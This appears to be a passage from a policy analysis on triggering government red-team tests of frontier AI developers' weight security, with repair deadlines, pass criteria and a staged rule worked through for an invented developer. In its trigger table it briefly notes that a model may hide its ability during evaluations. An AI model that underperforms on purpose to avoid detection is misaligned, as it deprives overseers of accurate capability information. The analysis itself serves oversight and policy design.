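| Higher weapons threshold | Substantially helps moderately resourced state programmes | Significantly helps attackers cause harm far beyond COVID-19 | Replaces scarce specialists; harm at least comparable to COVID-19 |
| Security for that threshold | ASL-4 expected | Company: at least ASL-3. Industry: roughly SL4 | Same as 3.0 |
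| Higher research threshold | Dramatic acceleration | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | Replaces research staff or doubles the pace |
| Security for that threshold | At least ASL-4, required | Company: security research projects. Industry: roughly SL4 | Same as 3.0 |

For a model past the research threshold, Anthropic itself plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on security, log and analyse all critical development work, and publish risk reports. These measures may well make theft harder, but the company could do all of them without reaching SL4 or letting an outside team attack its servers. It sets more detailed goals in a separate roadmap and describes them as public goals, not hard commitments.

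The policy also now treats doubtful cases differently. In 2025, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Under version 3.4, a model meets the research threshold if Anthropic determines that it does. Unclear evidence that could have required stronger security in 2025 may therefore no longer require it.

#### Why Anthropic changed the policy

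Anthropic's stated reason is a collective-action problem. If one careful developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. It would prefer third parties to govern all relevant developers, and has promised to take some further steps if it is confident that competitors are taking them too.

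Governments also affect how much security a developer needs. Anthropic would set the level according to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, and would not treat members of the regime as threats to each other's weights. An international agreement could therefore reduce the number of attackers a developer must defend against, but no company can negotiate one. Companies also lack some of the knowledge they need. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied Anthropic and OpenAI, argues that developers would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialised government expertise (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). RAND's view that SL5 is out of reach without the national-security community supports her argument.

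In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI is less sympathetic. It argues that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard stopped them. It wants a government body to set and enforce mandatory standards. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

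Anthropic's argument is strongest for measures that would slow a company down. Rosen accepts that isolating systems and restricting employees' access could slow the development of models, so a company that did this alone might fall behind. The argument is a much weaker reason to avoid a test. An attack by an authorised team would take up some employees' time, but it wouldn't put the company several months behind a rival. A company could therefore test how far it is below SL4 even if meeting SL4 alone would set it too far back.

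### Who orders the test and who performs it

Anthropic makes the main decisions internally. Staff prepare a risk report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

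Anthropic must get an outside review if it concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. The Trust can ask for one at other times, but it has not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The reviewers assess a written report and don't attack anything.

A legislator could avoid this dependence on the company by writing the law so that a test is automatically required once the measurement crosses the threshold. The agency would then have to send a team by a fixed date, and an official who wanted to postpone the test would have to justify the delay in writing. The developer could still dispute the measurement, but it couldn't prevent the test by doing nothing.

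Anthropic's conditions for outside reviewers would also suit a red team. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there, and their income should not depend entirely on AI developers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also proposes a federal law under which a system would rate evaluators and assign them to developers, so that a company can't choose the most lenient one. At OC5 there would be few evaluators to choose from, because only a government can fully simulate that class of attack.

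Cheaper attackers should test the developer first. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm, took over two OpenAI employee accounts. Their team was much smaller than the ten professionals in RAND's OC3 class. If a few people with a commercial AI model can find a weakness, it would be a waste to have the NSA spend weeks finding it again. A rule could require the developer to pass a commercial test shortly before the state-grade team arrives, as long as a failure doesn't postpone the state-grade test indefinitely.

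The rule also has to define the target of the test. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic completed a roadmap goal called "world-class internal red-teaming". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) explains that this meant building an automated system to find jailbreaks in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and comparing the results with those of its public bug bounties. This work is valuable, but it concerns what users can get out of the model. If a law required only "world-class red-teaming", a developer could comply without testing the security of its weights.

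### What counts as a pass

For a model past the research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that theft of the weights won't make anyone, including teams backed by top-tier states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would "likely" mean security "roughly" at SL4. Anthropic chose flexible wording because it can't yet predict which safeguards will work, and it admits that two organisations may disagree about what counts as a good argument. Flexible wording may suit a company policy, but a red team needs a result that doesn't depend on how persuasively the developer argues.

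A developer can also choose which attackers its safeguards have to stop. Faisal recounts that Anthropic, in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), wrote that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. Its current safeguards treated two kinds of attacker as "out of scope": sophisticated insiders, and states that use novel chains of zero-day flaws (flaws the defenders don't yet know about). Anthropic added that no frontier developer met this standard and that it was investing heavily to get there. A company deserves credit for publishing such a gap, but a state-grade red team imitates the attackers that Anthropic excluded. If the developer's own list determined the scope of the test, the developer could pass without facing them.

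#### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Rosen told the newspaper that neither company was "even fully" at that level. Reuters could not independently verify the report. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

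The objection is reasonable. An outside assessor may not know about a strong defence that the company keeps secret, so the true security level could be higher. But the assessor could also miss a forgotten copy of the weights, which would make it lower. There is little disagreement on the main point, since Anthropic had already reported in August that the most capable state attackers were beyond its safeguards. It is less certain how well either company would cope with a skilled criminal group or a less determined state. An inside assessment would reduce that uncertainty, and a live attack test would reduce it further.

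#### A pass mark that a red team can use

A rule could define a pass like this (the clause and its numbers are invented):

> The developer passes if an OC4 red team, given one employee's credentials and 90 days, fails to copy a decoy file out of any system that holds the model's weights.

The decoy lets the team show, without moving the real weights, that it could have stolen them. The decoy must be as big as the weights because SL4 defences partly depend on limiting how fast data can leave, and a small file might slip out unnoticed. RAND's OC4 operation lasts a year, so 90 days is short for a team that starts from nothing. The employee's credentials partly make up for the short time, since a real spy service might spend months getting them.

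Under this clause, a developer still passes if the team reaches the weight store and then runs out of time, even though the developer may have been a week from failing. The rule should therefore require repairs for every serious weakness the team finds, whether or not it copied the decoy.

### Deadlines for repair

In version 2.2, Anthropic promised that if it couldn't put the required ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly" to reduce the risk in the meantime. "Promptly" sets no deadline, so nobody can say on which day a company has broken that promise. The roadmap shows that Anthropic can work to a date. It gave itself until 1 January 2027 to finish the jailbreak system and finished almost three months early. But Anthropic set that deadline itself, and it can change its roadmap goals.

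A single legal deadline for all repairs would work badly. With 90 days for everything, a developer might leave a stolen password active for three months, yet have no honest way to rebuild a data centre in time. It would probably make a superficial repair and hope that the retest was gentle. The red team should instead propose a deadline for each weakness, and the agency should confirm it:

| Weakness | Possible deadline | If the developer needs longer |
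|---|---|---|
| Exposed account or forgotten copy of the weights | 3 days | Cut the affected system off from the network |
| Faulty software that guards the weights | 60 days | Reduce the number of people and programs with access |
| Badly designed network | 6 months | Move the weights to a safer site |
| Unsuitable building or chips | Dates for each stage of the work | Keep the most valuable models elsewhere |

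These periods are illustrative. They should run from the day the red team tells the developer about a weakness, which may be weeks before the full report is ready. A developer that missed a deadline would have to take the measure in the last column at once. This matters most for the slowest repairs, because construction delays are easy to justify and the weights stay exposed in the meantime. A repair should count as finished only when the red team has tried the same route again and failed.

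### What stops in the meantime

Most existing policies focus on holding back a model's release, as OpenAI did with Astra, but that does little to prevent theft of the weights. A developer that fails a security test should first have to stop copying the weights to new machines. If the weakness is serious, it should also have to stop using the model on any system connected to the point of entry.

It is better still to delay training, so that there are no new weights to steal. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) gives two reasons for the delay, which are to improve the security of the company's weights and to improve alignment (making the model behave as its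 developers intend). The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to other projects, including alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident caused the delay and that it will last longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

In the worked example, the weights were exposed for seven months when registration of the training run was the trigger. A six-week delay would reduce that only to five and a half months, and eliminating it would take a seven-month delay. Amodei considers even six weeks substantial, because the leading US developers are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A seven-month halt could therefore use up most of the lead that the security was meant to protect.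 This is a strong argument for an early trigger. If the developer finishes its repairs before pretraining is due to start, the threat of a halt can stay in place but will rarely have to be carried out.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company hopes to formalise its recent voluntary steps over time. According to ABC News, he also wants legislation to stop developers from training or releasing a model past certain capability thresholds unless they have made "corresponding improvements" to its safety and security. The block on training would be more useful against theft than the block on release, provided that the law defines "corresponding". Otherwise, a developer could buy new security software and argue that it had made an improvement.

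### Who learns the result

Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, so that many people can object if the public version is misleading. This is a good way to keep a company honest about its models, but a red-team report on how to steal those models should not be shared as widely, because a foreign intelligence service would need to recruit only one of the 200. Only the engineers who make the repairs and a few officials should see the unredacted findings, and each group should see only the part it needs.

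The board should get a shorter version that lists how serious each weakness is, what the repair will cost and when it is due. Directors can't order expensive construction if they don't know it is needed. Anthropic has been publicly traded since 19 November, so a failed test might also affect its share price. The rule should forbid anyone who knows the result from trading on it, and the drafter should check how secrecy fits with a listed company's duty to inform investors.

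Some information can be public. Anthropic discloses each redaction in its risk reports and tries to explain it briefly, which is worth copying. An agency could publish the date of a test, the class of attacker and whether the developer met its deadlines, but withhold news of any failure until the retest confirms the repair. If a repair is badly overdue, the agency could tell a congressional committee in private. That would put pressure on the developer and the agency without telling spies which company to attack.

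### Penalties and emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give the US government much stronger powers than any company policy does. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes four that could matter for the security of weights:

| Power | When it applies | Consequence | Live attack required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | Every year, for large developers | Up to $1 million per violation per day | No |
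| Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier | Continuously, for very large developers | Same | No |
| Incident report | After unauthorised access to weights, or another critical incident | Same | No |
| Emergency order | When a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Restrictions on the model; up to $10 million per violation per day for breaking the order | No |

The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own published framework, which must cover the cybersecurity of model weights. If the developer committed in its framework to repairing serious weaknesses within 60 days, missing that deadline could be a violation. But the developer writes the framework, subject to minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary, so it has little reason to include such a commitment unless it is one of those requirements.

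The licensed verifier assesses whether the developer's measures achieve "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation, which the bill defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a very broad standard for judging security. The summary describes no penalty for a poor assessment in itself. The verifier must refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, but the summary describes no similar step for a serious weakness that nobody is yet exploiting. This partly supports ARI's complaint that no law or proposal requires developers' safety practices to be adequate.

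The duty to report incidents covers *unauthorised* access to the weights, but a red team has permission. A developer could therefore argue that it doesn't have to report even a successful test attack, so a testing rule would need its own duty to report.

Whether the daily penalties would work depends on the cost of obeying. A developer that ignored one required repair for six months could owe up to about $183 million, which is about 0.2 per cent of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public. A company in a close race might prefer to pay. The penalties would be higher for several violations at once or for breaking an emergency order, and the bill adds criminal penalties for breaking such an order wilfully.

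Of the four powers, only an emergency order could stop training or internal use. The Secretary can issue a provisional order for up to 45 days and a final one for up to 90, and may renew the final order only with a fresh finding. Back to back, the two orders could last 135 days. Repairs and the retest take about 213 days in the worked example, so the Secretary would have to renew the final order once.

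The word "imminent" is the harder problem. A red team's report shows that a state could steal the weights, not that one is about to, and a court might reasonably find that a weakness alone does not justify an order. If the Secretary did have grounds for an order, it would have to state the conditions for lifting it, as every order must, and those could perhaps include passing a live attack test. This is the closest any of the four powers comes to state-grade testing, and it would be available only after the government had found an emergency.

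### Signs that a rule is failing

Regulators should be suspicious when a developer changes a threshold just as its models approach it. Between versions 3.0 and 3.4, Anthropic changed its higher weapons threshold from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that, according to the August risk report, Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

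Anthropic made one condition harder to meet and the other easier, which complicates a comparison that looks bad for the company. The old threshold applied only to weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the new one includes those with comparable effects. We can't tell from the published wording alone whether the models would have crossed the old threshold.

Anthropic also reworded its research threshold during 2026, partly because readers had found it ambiguous. In August, the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the speedup. METR's comparison uses a different baseline and a narrower set of tasks, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic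 has crossed the threshold. But when a measurement gets this close to the threshold, further changes to the definition need outside approval. The regulator could also require a developer to report its results under both the old and new wording for a year.

Tests can become narrower without anyone changing a threshold. The second year's red team might have to leave employees alone, stay out of one building or give a week's notice. Each restriction may have a good reason, such as an employee's complaint about a deceptive phone call, but a pass then means less than it did the year before. The agency should keep a list of everything each team was forbidden to try and worry if the list grows while results improve.

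Unrepaired findings are the easiest sign to count. Suppose a red team reports 12 serious weaknesses, the developer marks nine as repaired, and the retest confirms only five of those repairs. Seven weaknesses should then count as open, not the three in the developer's records. Some developers may reclassify a weakness as an "accepted risk", which removes it from the list without fixing it. If the next red team reaches the weights by a route the previous team reported, the trigger was early enough, but the developer did not use the time to close that route.

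## Combining triggers into one staged rule

When a developer orders chips, there is still time to test and repair its defences, but nobody knows yet whether the model trained on them will interest a foreign spy. Evaluating the model can help answer that question, but only once its weights exist and could be stolen. A rule can use both the chip order and the evaluation as triggers if each starts a different piece of work.

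### Six triggers compared

The last two triggers in this table need no capability threshold. A fixed calendar requires a test at regular intervals, and an incident trigger requires one after an intrusion or an intelligence warning.

| Trigger | Earliest moment | Who can observe it | How a developer could game it | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute or spending | Chip order, long before training | Developer, chip sellers, cloud providers, auditors | Split the work between companies | A huge run that produces an ordinary model | A small run with an excellent training method |
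| Dangerous-capability evaluation | First useful checkpoint | Developer and the evaluators it admits | Test late or with little effort | A model that has seen the answers | A model that needs better tools or hides its ability |
| AI research automation | When agents take over a noticeable share of the work | Almost only the developer | Redefine a "completed task" | Agents write most code but research is no faster | A rapid change between two reports |
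| National-security designation | Any time, even before the chip order | Officials with secret intelligence | Lobby the officials | A mistaken tip or a political grudge | A developer that officials are not watching |
| Fixed calendar | Any date the rule sets | Everyone | Tidy up before the test | A company with nothing worth stealing | A model finished between two tests |
| Intrusion or warning | First break-in that someone detects | Developer, intelligence services | Stop looking for intruders | Criminals who reach an unimportant system | A spy whom nobody detects |

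The main reason to combine triggers is that they mostly miss different cases. An evaluation may catch an efficient small developer that a compute threshold would miss. But the time lost before the evaluation can't be recovered, so the rule needs at least one trigger that comes before training.

#### Tests on a fixed calendar

European banks already face a calendar rule. *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), an article of the EU's financial-resilience law DORA, requires selected financial firms to undergo realistic attack tests at least every three years. The regulator can change the interval to suit a firm's risk. Guidance from the Austrian regulator FMA, titled *DORA*, also lists less demanding yearly tests of critical systems, and tests after incidents or large technical changes.

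Three years between tests is too long for an AI developer. If the last attack began at month −30 in the worked example, the next would begin at month +6, seven months after the weights became worth stealing. But with a fixed calendar, nobody has to agree on a model's capabilities, the agency can plan its staffing, and a routine test gives spies no hint about which model is valuable. The agency could announce the year of the test but keep the month secret, to make it harder for a developer to tidy up in advance.

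#### Tests after an incident

An intrusion gives direct evidence about a developer's defences, even if the intruder never gets near the weights. An event like the takeover of two OpenAI employee accounts in July 2026 could justify a test. Mitch and colleagues propose that AI developers report significant security incidents within 72 hours, and that those with repeated incidents face more frequent inspections. US nuclear regulators already direct inspectors to sites with recurring problems.

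The rule would have to define an incident, which may take years. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

An incident trigger also gives developers a reason not to look for intrusions, because a company with good detection will find more of them than a careless one and so face more tests. The rule could reduce this problem by requiring only a short follow-up test after an incident the developer reports promptly, and a full test after one it conceals.

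### If-then commitments and risk thresholds

The staged rule below adapts the if-then commitment, a promise developers already make that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections will be in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such commitments a key part of developers' safety frameworks. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls the capability a tripwire and suggests a buffer, so that the protections begin when evaluations show the tripwire is near. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, argues that people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can still accept such a commitment, because those who think it is far off expect to do little more than run evaluations.

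That bargain is harder to strike for state-grade testing. The buffer has to begin with the chip order, so a sceptic would have to accept an expensive test before anyone has evidence about the model. However, Karnofsky's framework is stricter about models past the tripwire, which a developer should not deploy or even store if it can't provide the required protection.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, divide the work between three kinds of threshold. Compute serves as the first filter, and capability thresholds as the main trigger for extra safety measures. A risk threshold, meaning a limit on how likely a given harm may be, helps officials decide where to set the capability threshold. For theft, the calculation could look like this:

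> highest acceptable chance that a theft causes a catastrophe = acceptable yearly risk / yearly chance of theft

Suppose officials accept a yearly risk of one in 1,000 that stolen weights cause a catastrophe. If an untested developer has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a year, it may hold only models whose theft would have less than a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a passed test cuts the chance of theft to 2 per cent, that limit rises to 5 per cent, so the developer may hold a more dangerous model at the same overall risk.

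All of these figures are invented, and real ones would be little better than guesses. US aviation rules can require certain catastrophic failures to happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, but nobody has a comparable record of weight thefts. If the true chance of theft at the untested developer were 20 per cent, its limit would fall to half a per cent. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, and warn that thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. The calculation can still show officials which assumption matters most.

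Officials should fix their thresholds before the developer orders its chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, praises the EU's Code of Practice for making developers define their risk tiers in advance, so they can't adjust their risk tolerance just before a release.

### A staged rule for an invented developer

This rule and its numbers are invented. Every test is at OC4, the class of a standard operation by a leading state, and ends with a retest of the repairs.

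Under the staged rule, a first test is due when a developer orders or rents enough chips to carry out 10²⁶ training operations in 150 days, or when its total AI spending reaches $200 million. A second test is due when evaluators cannot rule out a dangerous capability in a checkpoint. Until the developer passes, it may run the model only on systems that have already passed a test. Further tests are due every 24 months, or every 12 months once AI agents do a third of the developer's research work. An official may bring any test forward, with written reasons, but may not postpone one.

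A developer called Tamarack orders 20,000 chips at month −18, just enough to meet the first threshold. The new cluster will go into service at month −4. After getting permission, the red team attacks Tamarack's offices, staff and existing networks from month −16 to month −13. It also examines the plans for the new site. Tamarack finishes its repairs by month −7.

The red team could retest the repairs at once, but Tamarack has five months to spare, so the team waits three months for the new cluster and does the retest on the machines that will hold the weights. It finishes at month −3, two months before the weights are worth stealing. One month is a short time to examine a new site. If the team finds a serious fault there, Tamarack must repair it in two months or delay the training run.

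At month −3, evaluators test a checkpoint and cannot rule out that the model could break into hardened systems. The second test starts immediately because the team already has permission. The attack ends at month 0, the repairs at month +6 and the retest at month +7. Any fault that only this test reveals therefore leaves the weights exposed for eight months. During that time Tamarack's staff can still use the model, but only on the tested cluster, which leaves fewer places from which a thief could steal the weights.

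| Stage | When it starts | When the work ends | Effect on exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip order | Month −18 | Month −3 | Removes it for the faults found, with two months to spare |
| Checkpoint evaluation | Month −3 | Month +7 | Limits it to fewer machines for eight months |
| Research automation | Month +3, for example | Next attack starts at month +9 instead of +21 | Limits how long a new fault can go unnoticed |
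| Designation | Any time | Ten months later, if the team has permission | Removes it only if officials act by month −11 |

Research automation changes only the interval between tests because it is the hardest trigger to measure. If Tamarack and the agency argue for six months about whether agents do a third of the research, the next test may be six months late. That would do much less harm than delaying the first test by six months.

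Full tests also can't be repeated much more often than every 12 months. Even with permission in place, the attack, repairs and retest take ten months, so a team that returned every quarter would find many of the old repairs unfinished. Shorter visits could still check individual repairs.

The three-month attack may be too short. Mitch and colleagues found that commercial red teams typically work for two to three months, whereas CISA once spent eight months testing a federal agency by imitating a state attacker. An eight-month attack would still fit into the first stage. The attack would end at month −8, the repairs at month −2 and the retest at month −1, with no time to spare.

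### When a passed test expires

Each new model needs its own capability evaluation, but not necessarily its own security test, which measures the people, buildings and networks around the weights. If Tamarack trains three more models on the same cluster with the same staff, the red team would attack the same defences each time. One passed test can therefore cover all of them until those defences change.

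The EU's Code uses a similar shortcut for risk assessment. The text published by the European Commission lets a developer rely partly on an earlier model's assessment if the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and raises no new kind of risk. A security pass can carry over to new models more readily, since a better model doesn't weaken the developer's defenses. But a better model may attract a stronger attacker, so a pass at OC4 shouldn't cover a model that the strongest states would make a top priority.

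Tamarack will patch its software every week, so the rule can't cancel the pass after every change. It should cancel only the part that the change affects:

| Change | What happens to the pass |
|---|---|
| A new data centre or cloud partner will hold weights | The new site has no pass until the red team tests it; the old sites keep theirs |
| The developer rebuilds the network or software that guards the weights | The pass lapses for every site that uses the new system |
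| Contractors or AI agents gain access to the weight store | The red team repeats the insider part of the test |
| The developer merges with another company | The pass lapses wherever the two networks connect |
| A real intruder defeats a control that the red team had relied on | The whole pass lapses |
| A new model calls for protection against a stronger class of attacker | The pass covers only the older models |
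| The maximum interval ends | The whole pass lapses |

The developer should have to report the planned changes before making them. Otherwise it could move weights to a new cloud partner and only then ask for a test. The Code also requires developers to describe in advance what would invalidate their reasons for accepting a risk. A red team could similarly list the assumptions behind each passing result, such as "no contractor can reach the weight store".

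If an earlier model no longer counts as a safe reference, the Code gives developers that relied on it up to six months to find another or complete the work they had skipped. That is too lenient for a security pass, because six months would give a thief plenty of time to steal the weights. Developers should keep the weights off the changed systems until the red team has tested those systems.

### Three hard cases

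#### A small developer with a surprisingly capable model

Suppose a company with 40 employees finds a much better training method. It spends $60 million and trains a model with 8×10²⁴ operations, so the first stage never applies. At month 0, an evaluation shows that the model can find serious flaws in well-defended software.

The second stage now makes a test due, but the company has no earlier repairs to build on and the red team has no permission to begin. The full process takes 12 months, which leaves the weights exposed for 13 months in total. Moving them to a site that has already passed the test and deleting every other copy would be faster. If the move took one month, the total exposure would be two months.

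This depends on someone evaluating the model. The rule could require any developer to arrange an evaluation if its model beats a published score on a short public test, however little compute the model used. A developer that ignored this duty might escape notice until an official designated it.

Cost is another problem. Mitch and colleagues report that many firms with fewer than 50 employees find defence-security rules a serious barrier. Government red teams could test a small company free of charge, as they do with defence contractors. The company could also rent space at a tested site, which would cost less than building one but might make it dependent on a larger rival.

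#### A leader that splits its training

Tamarack could try to avoid the first stage by dividing its chips among three subsidiaries, with 7,000 each. One would do the pretraining, and the other two would continue the training with reinforcement learning. Each could perform about 3.6×10²⁵ operations in 150 days, well below the threshold, but together they could perform about 1.1×10²⁶.

Counting the chips and spending of affiliated companies together stops a developer from avoiding the trigger by splitting work among them. Tamarack could still use two independent partners, so the rule should also count the compute already spent on a model's weights toward the total of any company that receives them for further training. The agency would count the partners' planned work together, and should be able to learn of the plan from their contracts before training starts.

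The red team should then test all three companies. Splitting the work makes theft easier, because the weights have to move between companies, each with its own staff and network, and a thief needs to get into only the weakest one.

#### More developers due than testers

Government red teams are already short of people. Mitch and colleagues describe chronic staffing and retention problems and heavy demand from the military, and CISA lost red-team staff in early 2025.

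Testing developers instead of models makes the workload much smaller. Each test occupies a red team for four of the 12 months, three for the attack and one for the retest, so one team can test three developers a year. Khan puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five, so testing each of them every year would require two teams. The European think tank interface estimated that about 33 models exceeded the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, and testing each of those once a year would require 11 teams.

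The agency should usually start with developers whose weights are already exposed. Suppose one team is free, and both Tamarack and the small developer are waiting. If the team goes to the small developer first, Tamarack's attack starts three months late and its repairs end at month −4, exactly when the new cluster opens. Its retest still ends at month −3, so the delay does Tamarack no harm. If the team starts with Tamarack instead, the small developer's weights stay exposed for three more months. A second three-month delay would leave Tamarack's weights exposed for a month, so the agency can delay Tamarack this way only once.

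If two developers have equally urgent deadlines, the agency could compare their incident reports and network scans to decide which to test first. Developers whose best models are worse than one anyone can download should be tested last.

The rule must also cover tests that the agency can't carry out in time. OpenAI's proposal for capability evaluations would let a developer release its model without penalty if the government missed the deadline. Khan objects that such a requirement is weakest when the agency is most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. For a security test, the extension could last 90 days. Meanwhile, the developer would keep its weights on systems that had already passed, and a commercial team would do as much of the test as it could.

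If the agency still had no team after 90 days, it could let the developer proceed after the commercial test, but that would accept a real risk of theft by a state. Blocking the developer indefinitely would punish it for the government's staff shortage. A second short extension, with a report to Congress on the missing testers, seems better than either, but it would be a poor substitute for hiring more people.

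### Do early tests waste testers' time?

A sceptic could object that in the first test, the testers spend three months on systems that Tamarack may replace before its new cluster opens. They could have spent those months at a developer whose weights were already worth stealing.

Suppose the team finds 12 serious faults. Seven are on old servers that Tamarack will soon scrap, so the work of finding them is mostly wasted. The other five are in staff habits, the login system and the plans for the new building, all of which will still matter when the model is finished. Karnofsky, writing about if-then commitments, similarly argues that strong security for weights helps against many threats, including some nobody has predicted.

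Faults found early are also quicker to fix. Suppose a badly placed network room takes a month to correct on the drawings but 12 months once the building is finished. If the first attack began only when the cluster opened at month −4, it would end at month −1. The repair would take until month +11 and the retest until month +12, so the weights would be exposed for 13 months. Avoiding that exposure is probably worth some wasted work on old servers.

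The objection is strongest for a new company with a few rented servers and an empty building site. A full attack would take a team three months and produce few findings that stayed relevant. The agency could begin with a purple-team exercise, in which the attackers work openly with the defenders. Mitch and colleagues suggest this as a first step for AI developers that are nervous about letting government hackers in. The exercise could last a few weeks and focus on the building plans, the login system and the hiring process. The team would save the covert attack until the first part of the new site was ready, and the developer would keep valuable weights off the site until it passed.
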